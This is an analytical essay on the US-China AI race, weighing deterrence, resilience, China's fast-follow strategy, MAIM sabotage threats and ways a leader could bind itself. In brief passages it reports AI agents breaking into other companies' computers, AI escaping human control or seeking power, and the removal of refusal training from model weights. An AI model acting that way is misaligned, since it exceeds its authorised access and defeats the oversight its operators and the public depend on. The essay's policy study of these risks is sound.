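In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democracies could slow down by up to the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (2026), by the education writer Stefan Bauschard, quotes his reasons. He argued that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks (risks that AI systems will not pursue the goals people intend) that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided an accident, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. The danger of an accident does not depend on Chinese intentions, and only the military danger would remain if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones.

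If the democracies have a lead of six to nine months, they can spend only that long on safety without losing it, however dangerous their models turn out to be. They can get more time only by lengthening the lead, which is one reason to combine a slowdown at home with stricter controls on chips for China. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) argues instead that an American slowdown would slow China too. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on copying American models, the democracies could slow down by more than their lead and still stay ahead.

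In a paper in May, Anthropic argued that a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better training methods, and that as AI does more of the experimenting, the advantage compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic expects governments to deploy new abilities in targeting, hacking or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". It gives the example of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure further.

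Yet the paper claims much less than Aschenbrenner did. Its scenarios for 2028 involve hacking, economic influence and a shifting military balance, but no nuclear power is disarmed in them. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because there may be no point at which one side has won for good, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". On this account second place is dangerous, but a country could recover from it. Anthropic would also gain commercially from the limits it recommends on Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to check each step of its argument.

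US officials have put this view more strongly, with fewer reasons. By June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China getting ahead America's biggest risk in AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter". He added that even American defences and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, would not matter, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

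Bessent did not explain how a lead in AI would make missile defences useless. The Straits Times thought the remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so they may reflect how he wanted to win that argument more than what he expects China to do. By November he was describing talks with Beijing about testing models and about reporting serious incidents, though neither government had committed to slowing down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

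Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, has argued most plainly that a lost lead in AI could be permanent. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, compares the present with the Cold War, when the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building missiles faster. Brose thinks this would not work with AI because the leader's systems would keep improving faster than the runner-up's. "There's such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable," he said. He may be right if the runner-up has to discover everything for itself. But the American lead in 2026 is short partly because China does not have to, and the United States might be able to use the same methods if it fell behind.

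### Losing influence without losing a war

A leader might also dominate the AI era without attacking anyone. Anthropic expects the leading country to shape rules that help determine whose interests AI serves. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that if China dominated the world's AI supply, from chips to finished models, it could embed models "with CCP characteristics" in other countries' systems. People who asked those models about politics or history might then get the Chinese Communist Party's answers.

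None of this requires disarming a nuclear power or even recursive self-improvement, and it may not require the best models. In Anthropic's worse scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but they are cheap and good enough, and run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres across the poorer parts of the world. Beijing gains influence over those markets while in second place. A country that cares mainly about setting the rules should therefore worry as much about prices and exports as about who has the most capable model.

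A government does not have to lead the world in AI to use it against its own citizens. Anthropic reports that the Chinese government already does so while its laboratories are behind. The company fears that AI will let governments watch and punish people without needing human enforcers, and in January Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An American lead might keep such a system from spreading abroad, but it would not by itself end repression in Xinjiang.

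### The same argument from Beijing

The military argument applies equally to whichever country is behind. China is second now, so if the argument is sound, Beijing has more immediate reason to be afraid than Washington.

A Chinese official could find plenty of support for that fear in American writing. Waller writes in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* that "We can afford no peer competitor in AI, let alone a dominant foe." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Anthropic wants to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the release of Mythos Preview, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

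Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. But the commitment problem would be at its worst at that point, because nobody could make the United States keep its promise.

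Americans may answer that a democracy is a safer leader because voters and courts can restrain it. Beijing has reason to doubt this, partly because Amodei in January ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. Chinese state media had read his September proposal as containment. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. He pointed to China's control of rare earths as a way to prevent it.

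Gao's words do not show that China's leaders accept the whole chain of reasoning. If Brookings is right about their goals, they may care more about factories than superintelligence, and so could tolerate an American lead at the frontier. That tolerance might not last if they came to share Aschenbrenner's beliefs. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. The bigger lead that Washington wants for its own safety could therefore convince Beijing that it had to act before it lost the chance.

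If both governments accepted the argument, neither could agree to be second. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the result a "suicide region", in which both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

### From better models to domination

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never defines a lead and asserts, without showing how, that a Chinese lead would result in Chinese domination, which debaters would call "an incomplete link chain". One country can have the better model for mathematics while another has more robots or better cyber defences, and the best model in September may be second-best in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. A Chinese system that could disable American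 weapons, and that American systems could neither detect nor counter, would be a serious threat wherever China stood in the rankings. Even then, it would matter whether the system worked reliably outside a test and how long the United States would take to find a defence.

Drones also need minerals, factories and trained units. The sources disagree about how quickly armed forces can adopt new AI. Anthropic expects them to use new capabilities within weeks. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. Both may be right, but about different weapons, since hackers can use a new tool almost at once, while an air force has to train people to work with drones and change how it fights.

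Supporters of the argument can reply that superintelligence would remove these obstacles, since it would design the drones, run the factories and plan the campaign. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep everything else aside. Amodei warns elsewhere in the same essay that AI may escape human control, yet in the passage on China he imagines it as an obedient instrument of the state that built it. If the AI is strong but disobedient, the leader may lose as badly as the runner-up. The argument therefore holds only if the AI is strong enough to overturn the balance of power and still does as its government wants, a premise that supporters seldom state.

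A weakness of Bauschard's demand for evidence is that a country might get proof that a lead is decisive only when its rival used it, and if Brose is right, it would then be too late to respond. Governments prepare for invasions without being certain they will happen, and even a 5 per cent chance of subjugation would justify spending a great deal on chips, security and defences. It is harder to justify taking risks with the AI itself, because if hurrying adds a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, a country may only be exchanging one catastrophe for another that is just as likely. Beijing can also cite a 5 per cent chance of its own subjugation to justify hurrying.

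Governments can test parts of this argument before the outcome is settled, because each step can be true or false independently of the others. They can watch whether the leader's advantage grows when the runner-up has enough chips, and how long armed forces take to use a new model. The United States has been months ahead for much of 2026, and an American company has had Mythos Preview since at least April, but this has not visibly allowed Washington to dictate terms to Beijing. That counts against the idea that any lead is dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might change the balance far more suddenly than any model of 2026.

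## The view that a well-protected state can live with second place

Even if superintelligence made the leading state certain to win a war, fighting would make sense only if the gains outweighed the damage that state would suffer. People who think a state can live with second place therefore focus more on that damage than on the odds of winning. They argue that a nuclear-armed state can keep the damage unacceptably high however good its rival's AI becomes. Some add that a country can protect much of what nuclear weapons don't, such as its power grid and economy, without owning the best models.

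### What retaliation protects

Fearon discusses AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-guided drones, and that it can resist extortion over its vital interests. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker generally had to beat a country's army before it could inflict the most harm on the population, so safety depended on soldiers, tanks and the economy that paid for them. A nuclear-armed state can hit the attacker's cities even while losing on the battlefield.

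Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's. He thinks its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. The huge American advantage in warheads and conventional forces hasn't persuaded the Kim family to stop building nuclear weapons. But the Kims also held on to power from the armistice of 1953 to their first nuclear test in 2006, with China's backing and enough artillery in range of Seoul to do great damage if the North were invaded. Nuclear weapons may therefore explain less of their survival than Fearon suggests.

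Russia is a better test, because it has no stronger ally to protect it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But Moscow can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war over any issue that matters enough to it, which limits what Washington can demand. Winter-Levy expects the same limit to apply to a country with a large lead in AI. Russia's arsenal still leaves the United States considerable freedom to act against it, however, including by arming Ukraine and imposing sanctions that have deprived Russia of money and markets.

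Like Jervis, Fearon thinks resolve can matter more than strength in a crisis between nuclear powers. He compares such a crisis to an auction in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war.

Suppose the leading state wants to overthrow the runner-up's government. Success would be worth 5 to the leader, survival is worth 50 to the runner-up, and for either side a nuclear war would be 100 worse than giving way. A side that values winning at v does better by standing firm as long as the risk of war is below v ÷ (v + 100). The leader should give way once the risk passes about 5 per cent, while the runner-up can hold out until it reaches about 33 per cent.

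Better AI changes these limits only if it makes a nuclear war less harmful to the leader. If missile defences halved the damage, the leader would accept a risk of about 9 per cent, still far below the runner-up's limit. It would have to avoid nine-tenths of the damage to match the runner-up. But if the two sides were quarrelling over a reef that each valued at 5, they would start with the same limit, and halving the damage would give the leader the advantage. Fearon accepts that the first countries to exploit AI in battle may be able to seize marginal territory, in some cases even from a nuclear power.

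Neither government can know the other's limit, and each may misjudge its own. In what Winter-Levy calls a "balance of nerves", a runner-up's safety would depend partly on whether its leaders stayed calm and whether the other side expected them to.

This view assumes that enough of the runner-up's weapons would survive a first strike. There is a technical dispute over whether AI could find its submarines and missiles or disable the systems that command them. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all doubt that AI would give an attacker enough confidence to strike first. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for rivals to respond, could change this assessment.

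Uncertainty about what AI can do may restrain the leader but still alarm the runner-up. The leader has to be almost sure of success before it attacks, while even a small chance that its deterrent has stopped working can frighten the runner-up. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A state that is safe in second place could still start a preventive war because its government believes it is in danger.

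States without nuclear weapons have much less protection. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to create similar opportunities, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan that opens with AI-aided strikes on American forces in the region. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. That would help a second-place state that got the technology in time. Others would need nuclear weapons of their own or an ally willing to risk its own cities to defend them. More governments may want nuclear weapons if these make second place bearable.

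### Resilience as a substitute for leading

A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over every cyberattack on a hospital, especially when it doesn't know who was responsible. Several researchers at RAND think a state can reduce its exposure to such attacks through resilience, the ability to absorb damage and keep working.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes its title from nuclear strategy, where a force that could "ride out" an attack did not have to fire back at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller explain that the superpowers feared a surprise attack in the 1950s, so a crisis put both under pressure to act quickly. By the late 1960s their arsenals were much more likely to survive such an attack, and their leaders could wait. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States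 to get through the transition to AGI in a similar position, without having to treat each Chinese advance as an emergency.

Under their strategy, a state would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The first task might involve hardening or concealing data centres, two of the defences that Mueller discusses in his earlier chapter. The aim is neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They compare the transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where the crew has limited control over its speed, can't see past the next boulder, and needs to keep the boat upright more than it needs to overtake anyone.

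Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the country in the lead, and they do not advise it to let China overtake it. But their reasoning applies at least as well to a country in second place. A state that expects to survive its rival's next advance has time to find a counter, so it doesn't have to match the advance immediately or sabotage the laboratory behind it.

Whether the trailing state would have enough time depends on how fast AI improves. In 2025 Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Amodei's account of AI already speeding up its own development makes Mueller's timeline for AGI look less reliable than it did, though armies and economies may still need that long to absorb it.

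In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND researcher, proposes a strategy centred on resilience, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It is an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Under Mazarr's strategy, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely, disperse their own AI facilities, and prepare their societies to keep running when systems fail. He compares this to a secure second strike, because an attacker could not expect to get away with an attack.

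Mazarr's confidence depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. A leader might then be far ahead in software but only slightly ahead in biology, with no single moment at which it could dominate everyone. He doesn't think resilience is enough by itself, so his strategy also requires continued investment in AI to keep the country from falling "decisively behind", even if it comes second.

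Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a more ambitious claim, that resilience could let a runner-up finish ahead. He builds on Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. He expects AI agents acting at great speed inside banks, power grids and supply chains to cause more of these accidents. He therefore measures a country's gain from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Reaching advanced AI first gives a country only an early lead, because these net benefits accumulate over many years.

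In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up gets the same AI later than the winner but has 5 per cent lower costs because it is better prepared. If advanced AI brings benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 90, the winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up, with costs of 85.5, gains 14.5. If the runner-up starts two years late, its total gain passes the winner's about six and a half years after the winner began. If the winner's costs are 102 instead, it loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1.

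But this works quickly only when AI does almost as much harm as good. If the harm to the winner is 20, the runner-up's advantage is only 1 a year, and it needs 162 years to catch up. Jackson agrees that resilience matters less when accidents are rare and do little damage. His illustration assumes that the runner-up suffers no harm until it has advanced AI of its own. Yet he expects the damage to spread across borders when harms exceed benefits, so the winner's accidents would probably hurt the runner-up before it had gained anything.

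His practical advice applies even if the runner-up never overtakes anyone. A country can limit how many actions an AI agent may take in an hour, and keep manual controls so that engineers can run a power grid without AI. Data centre operators can learn to shut off one misbehaving system without cutting off all their other customers. These precautions reduce the harm from both the country's own AI and the leader's. A country that never joined the sprint would also avoid its cost, which in the United States is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

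### A race without a finish line

The economist Jason Furman doubts that the AI race has an end. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, an interview from September 2026, he compares frontier AI to a car whose top speed keeps rising. A racing driver cares whether it can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but 100 is plenty for almost everyone else. As models improve, fewer and fewer people may need the best one.

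Furman puts cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research in that group. In security, he says, second best "just may not work", because a system's value depends on how it compares with the rival's. A model that finds nine-tenths of the flaws in a country's software won't stop an attacker whose model finds the rest. In most of the economy, organizations such as hospitals and factories don't become less productive because a foreign competitor has a better model, although they may lose some business. Furman expects the broader economic effects to depend much more on how people use AI in their jobs than on which country reached the frontier first.

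He also sees little so far that ties customers to the leader. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses ChatGPT can easily work with someone who uses Claude, and switching between them is fairly easy. Furman thinks the United States might protect a small edge, but that each country will keep learning from the other's discoveries. He acknowledges that the frontier makes some people rich, since it helps determine the value of AI companies and so their owners' wealth.

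On this account, a state in second place can keep its prosperity much more easily than its security. Furman is optimistic about the economy, but that gives a state no reason to neglect its defences or to stop fearing that a rival's better hackers could get into its military networks. Against that threat, a runner-up would have to rely on deterrence and resilience.

The car comparison also leaves out recursive self-improvement, since a faster car does not help engineers design the next one. With AI, the few users who need the best model might include the laboratories building its successor. Hospitals and factories that had been content with last year's model might no longer be if the leader's economy began to grow several times faster than their own country's.

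### China's bet on following and applying

China seems willing to accept second place for now. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then it accepts that its models may be one or two years behind, uses smuggled chips and stolen American advances to keep the gap from growing, and tries to lead in applications. The United States might have a smarter model answering questions in a data centre while China uses an older one to run factories and fly drones.

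Official targets fit this description. China's AI Plus programme calls for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line*. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing also wants AI to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries by 2030. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that officials want AI throughout the economy, but in forms they can monitor and steer.

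RAND's researchers expected China to remain "at least a close second", but the Chinese government aims to be first by 2030. China also did not choose its strategy entirely freely. Choyleva's *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* suggests that China put more weight on spreading AI because it could not get the best chips. China's behaviour is therefore evidence that a great power can tolerate second place for some years while it tries to catch up, but much weaker evidence that it would accept second place permanently.

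The strategy still has some advantages. Choyleva cites an estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost an average of $0.03 per benchmark test, compared with $3.16 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At that price, businesses can use AI for tasks that would never justify the cost of a frontier model. On a pig farm in Hebei, a robot that uses computer vision to find the right spot gave needle-free vaccinations with a 93.3 per cent success rate. Choyleva does not think China has given up on the frontier, because better models also make its cheap ones more useful.

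In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, warns against making too much of such evidence. Qian thinks Americans exaggerate China's advantages, including its success in spreading AI, partly because they mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole country. The 70 per cent target is an ambition, and the pig farm is a single example. Qian wants to calm Americans who fear losing the race, but the same point should worry Beijing, because if China's lead in applications is smaller than it looks, it may not make up for weaker models.

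Alexander has a different objection. He thinks China's leaders can be relaxed about a gap of a year or two only because they don't really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. If American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that point, a lead in robots and drones would count for much less. Mazarr thinks such a jump is unlikely, and notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of grave disadvantage approaching. Their view explains Beijing's patience but doesn't show that it is justified. If Beijing were wrong, it would have to rely on its nuclear weapons, which might preserve the state but would do little for its share of the world economy.

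### When the AI itself is the danger

Loss of control is harder for a runner-up to guard against, because deterrence works by persuading a government not to attack. A government that has lost control of its AI has not decided to attack anyone, and threatening its cities would not help it regain control. A runner-up could threaten retaliation in advance to make the leader more careful, but the threat would be hard to believe if the leader expected to be among the first victims anyway. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own.

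Resilience is more useful, at least against smaller failures. The precautions Jackson recommends might contain an AI agent that had broken into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But Jackson deliberately leaves human extinction out of his scenarios, and manual controls for the power grid would be little use against a superintelligence that was trying to disable them. Mazarr's programme includes research on keeping AI under control. A runner-up can apply that research to its own systems but cannot make the leader do the same.

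Furman treats rogue AI as a shared problem and favours working on it with China. On a visit there in May, he found sincere concern about AI safety. Taking the lead would not remove the danger, because a country can lose control of its own AI as well as be harmed by a rival's. Fearon adds that if AI could confer godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, since people could not safely trust even their own government with them. A runner-up with nuclear weapons and backup generators might still have no say in how carefully the leader builds its AI.

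## The view that second place is safe only if the leader is bound

Nuclear weapons and resilience may protect a runner-up from some of what a leader could do, but they leave the leader free to build whatever it likes. Some writers think a state can accept second place only if something stops the leader from using its advantage against others, or from getting too far ahead. No court can enforce such limits on a government, so the runner-up has to rely on its own threats or on a promise that the leader would find hard to break.

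### A threat to sabotage the leader

The best-known threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to be the only one with superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may harm everyone if it doesn't. The rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait to see which happens, and a state that expects this has good reason not to start.

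A runner-up can make this threat without the best models if it has spies, hackers and, as a last resort, missiles. It could begin by secretly spoiling the leader's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think frontier AI is currently an easy target because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

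Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM partly as a description of the situation states are already in. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks this claim into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the runner-up. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Second, China must be willing to attack and able to delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts the first step at about 70 per cent and each of the others at about 60 per cent, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, which gives about 25 per cent for all three. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can think each step is more likely than not and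 still expect that the three won't all happen.

Events in 2026 have provided little visible support for the description. The recursive self-improvement that Amodei reported in September is close to the activity that Hendrycks and his co-authors most want states to deter, yet Beijing publicly responded by complaining and then holding talks. Any sabotage might be secret. Hendrycks and Khoja also set their threshold at research that AI does entirely by itself, so they could say that nobody has crossed it yet.

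Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend making MAIM stronger and more orderly, because states that feel threatened and have agreed on nothing may attack too early or too hard. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond at each stage, starting with the mildest measure. They would let rivals inspect some of what they were building and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance. Delaney adds that governments that favour this approach should build their data centres far from cities and military bases, so that a rival could destroy them without killing many people.

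A country that followed this advice would deliberately leave its own AI open to attack, which is nearly the opposite of the resilience that Mazarr recommends. A runner-up would struggle to combine the two approaches, because it can't credibly threaten the leader's data centres if they can survive any attack.

### Whether the threat would work

The runner-up can deter the leader only if it can see what the leader is doing, knows which developments it will not accept, and has a response strong enough to matter but limited enough that the leader believes the runner-up would use it. Critics have found problems with each requirement.

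Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, and a state under attack usually knows who fired. AI improves gradually, so the leader can advance in steps each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. The leader might also hide its training or spread it across many sites. Even if everything happened in the open, a foreign government might not be able to tell how dangerous a new system was.

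In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weak on most of them. He argues that fully automated AI research is a poor red line because a state that waits until then has almost no time to react. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade the leader to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections the runner-up may not know when to carry out the threat.

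Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ordinary espionage is enough to begin with, and that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. The example is fair, but a blackout happens on a particular date, while AI's share of a laboratory's research can grow gradually. If that share rises from 40 per cent in March to 45 per cent in April, there may be no day on which the other side feels entitled to attack.

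The response itself may be too weak. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one after an attack. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. He has also taken part in exercises simulating an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed them down, but he had not seen it stop either of them. Physical attacks would have to be enormous, and Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

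Delay alone may not deter a leader that thinks the prize is huge. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the leader loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well try. Suppose dominance would be worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 5. If the only penalty is losing the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is at least 95 per cent likely to succeed. If the attacks also do 50 worth of damage to the rest of the country, whether or not they stop the project, trying is worthwhile only if sabotage is less than 45 per cent likely to succeed. A runner-up whose sabotage would probably, but not almost certainly, succeed would therefore have to threaten more than the AI project. Abecassis expects this to push MAIM away from sabotage and towards punishment, which is much more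 likely to lead to war.

The leader can make threats too, so it need not let others bind it. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to some cyberattacks, and Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

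The worst case is a crisis in which both sides believe in MAIM but neither can see clearly what the other is doing. Each would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, knowing that if it waited too long it might never get another chance to strike. Rehman and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM also fails if one government doesn't believe in it, because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, the threat works only on decision-makers who have already accepted the theory, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but an American president who thought this way would not understand why China was threatening his data centres.

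Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A frightened state might still attack, with worse information and no agreed first step short of war. They also think the comparison with nuclear deterrence has misled the critics. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, so the victim must know who attacked it and have weapons left. MAIM threatens to stop the project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and it can work even if nobody learns who carried out the sabotage. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined leader, because the leader would have to spend money on defence and, by carrying on, would show that it couldn't be trusted.

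This is a persuasive defence of a smaller claim. If sabotage delays the leader, it helps a runner-up that is catching up or expects to find a counter to the leader's weapons. It helps much less if the runner-up is falling further behind, because it only postpones the outcome the runner-up fears. The leader can also sabotage the runner-up, probably with better tools, so MAIM could keep the second-placed state second. *Against racing to AGI* also raises the possibility that states policing each other in this way will want AI that strongly favours their own side, and that such AI might be more likely to seek power for itself and harder to control.

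Whether MAIM is desirable depends partly on values. Delaney thinks it depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. An American who thinks uncontrolled AI is nearly certain without a long delay might welcome Chinese sabotage, though most American officials presumably would not.

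### What the leader could promise, and what a rival could check

A threat of sabotage must come with a promise not to attack if the leader stops, because a leader that expects an attack either way has no reason to stop. Promises matter more if the threat is weak. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if AI made this easy. Under their strategy, which they call "restraint", the United States would keep developing AI without slowing down but limit what it did with the results. This is closer to what scholars call assurance, meaning the steps a stronger party takes to make credible its promise not to threaten a weaker one.

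An aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one, since both want to avoid being attacked before they gain their advantage. The rival will therefore believe a promise only if the leader would lose a lot by breaking it. In the model Patell and Guest use, an aggressive leader would gain V by dominating its rival and lose m by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V.

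Spending money up front does not give the leader a reason to hold back later. If it spends m now to prove its good intentions, it can later dominate its rival and end up with V − m, or hold back and end up with −m. Domination is still better by V, however large m is. A penalty gives the leader a reason to hold back only if holding back avoids the penalty. Even then, a fine that would ruin a country today might be trivial once AI had made its economy many times larger.

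Diplomacy is the easiest way to start. American officials could say repeatedly, in public and in private, that they would respect other countries' sovereignty. A rival can check whether these statements stay the same from year to year and match what the officials do, but it can't check what a future president will want. Such statements are also easy to make, so they prove little by themselves. Patell and Guest still think regular meetings are worthwhile, because they give each new government a chance to renew the promise and let the United States find out whether anyone still believes it.

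The United States could also write limits into the AI. Developers already publish specifications that set out how a model should behave, and these could include a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. A rival could read the specification and test the public models, but not the ones that the Pentagon kept to itself. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also undo the training that makes it refuse requests, with little computing power. The rival would have to be sure that there were no secret data centres either. Even a model with the rule might help to build a successor without it. A rule that no later developer could remove might solve this, but it would be dangerous because people could not correct it if it turned out to be a mistake.

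Limits in hardware might be harder to remove. Some researchers want to build mechanisms into AI chips that would stop them from running certain systems. A rival with permission to inspect a data centre could in principle confirm that its chips had these mechanisms. The technology may take several years to develop, and it would have to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work when the two are often the same. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still discover a new material or a better motor, and engineers could use either in a drone.

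A rival can observe more of American institutions because so much of their work is public. A president could appoint people who have argued for respecting other countries' sovereignty, although they might change their minds or lose their jobs. Congress could require its approval before any first strike, by which Patell and Guest mean an attack designed to prevent retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. A rival could read the law and watch the votes, but it would also remember that presidents ordered strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without asking Congress first.

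The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI-directed drones or hackers might last only an afternoon and involve hardly any soldiers, so the bill would not have covered it. Covert action is even harder to monitor. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but can tell only eight congressional leaders or, in some cases, delay telling them. Congress could close these gaps and demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, but a foreign government would still have to trust that Congress was being told the truth. The new demands might also make that government suspect that the United States had such programmes.

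The measures that are easiest to check therefore bind the leader least. Patell and Guest describe some stronger ones, which they admit the United States is very unlikely to accept today. For example, it could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them over the internet, with the host agreeing to seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. A rival could count the chips, and the United States would lose them only if it broke its word, so the threat of losing them is the kind that can bind it. But the threat would work only if the loss would hurt a country that was about to dominate the world, and the United States might attack the host at the same time as the rival.

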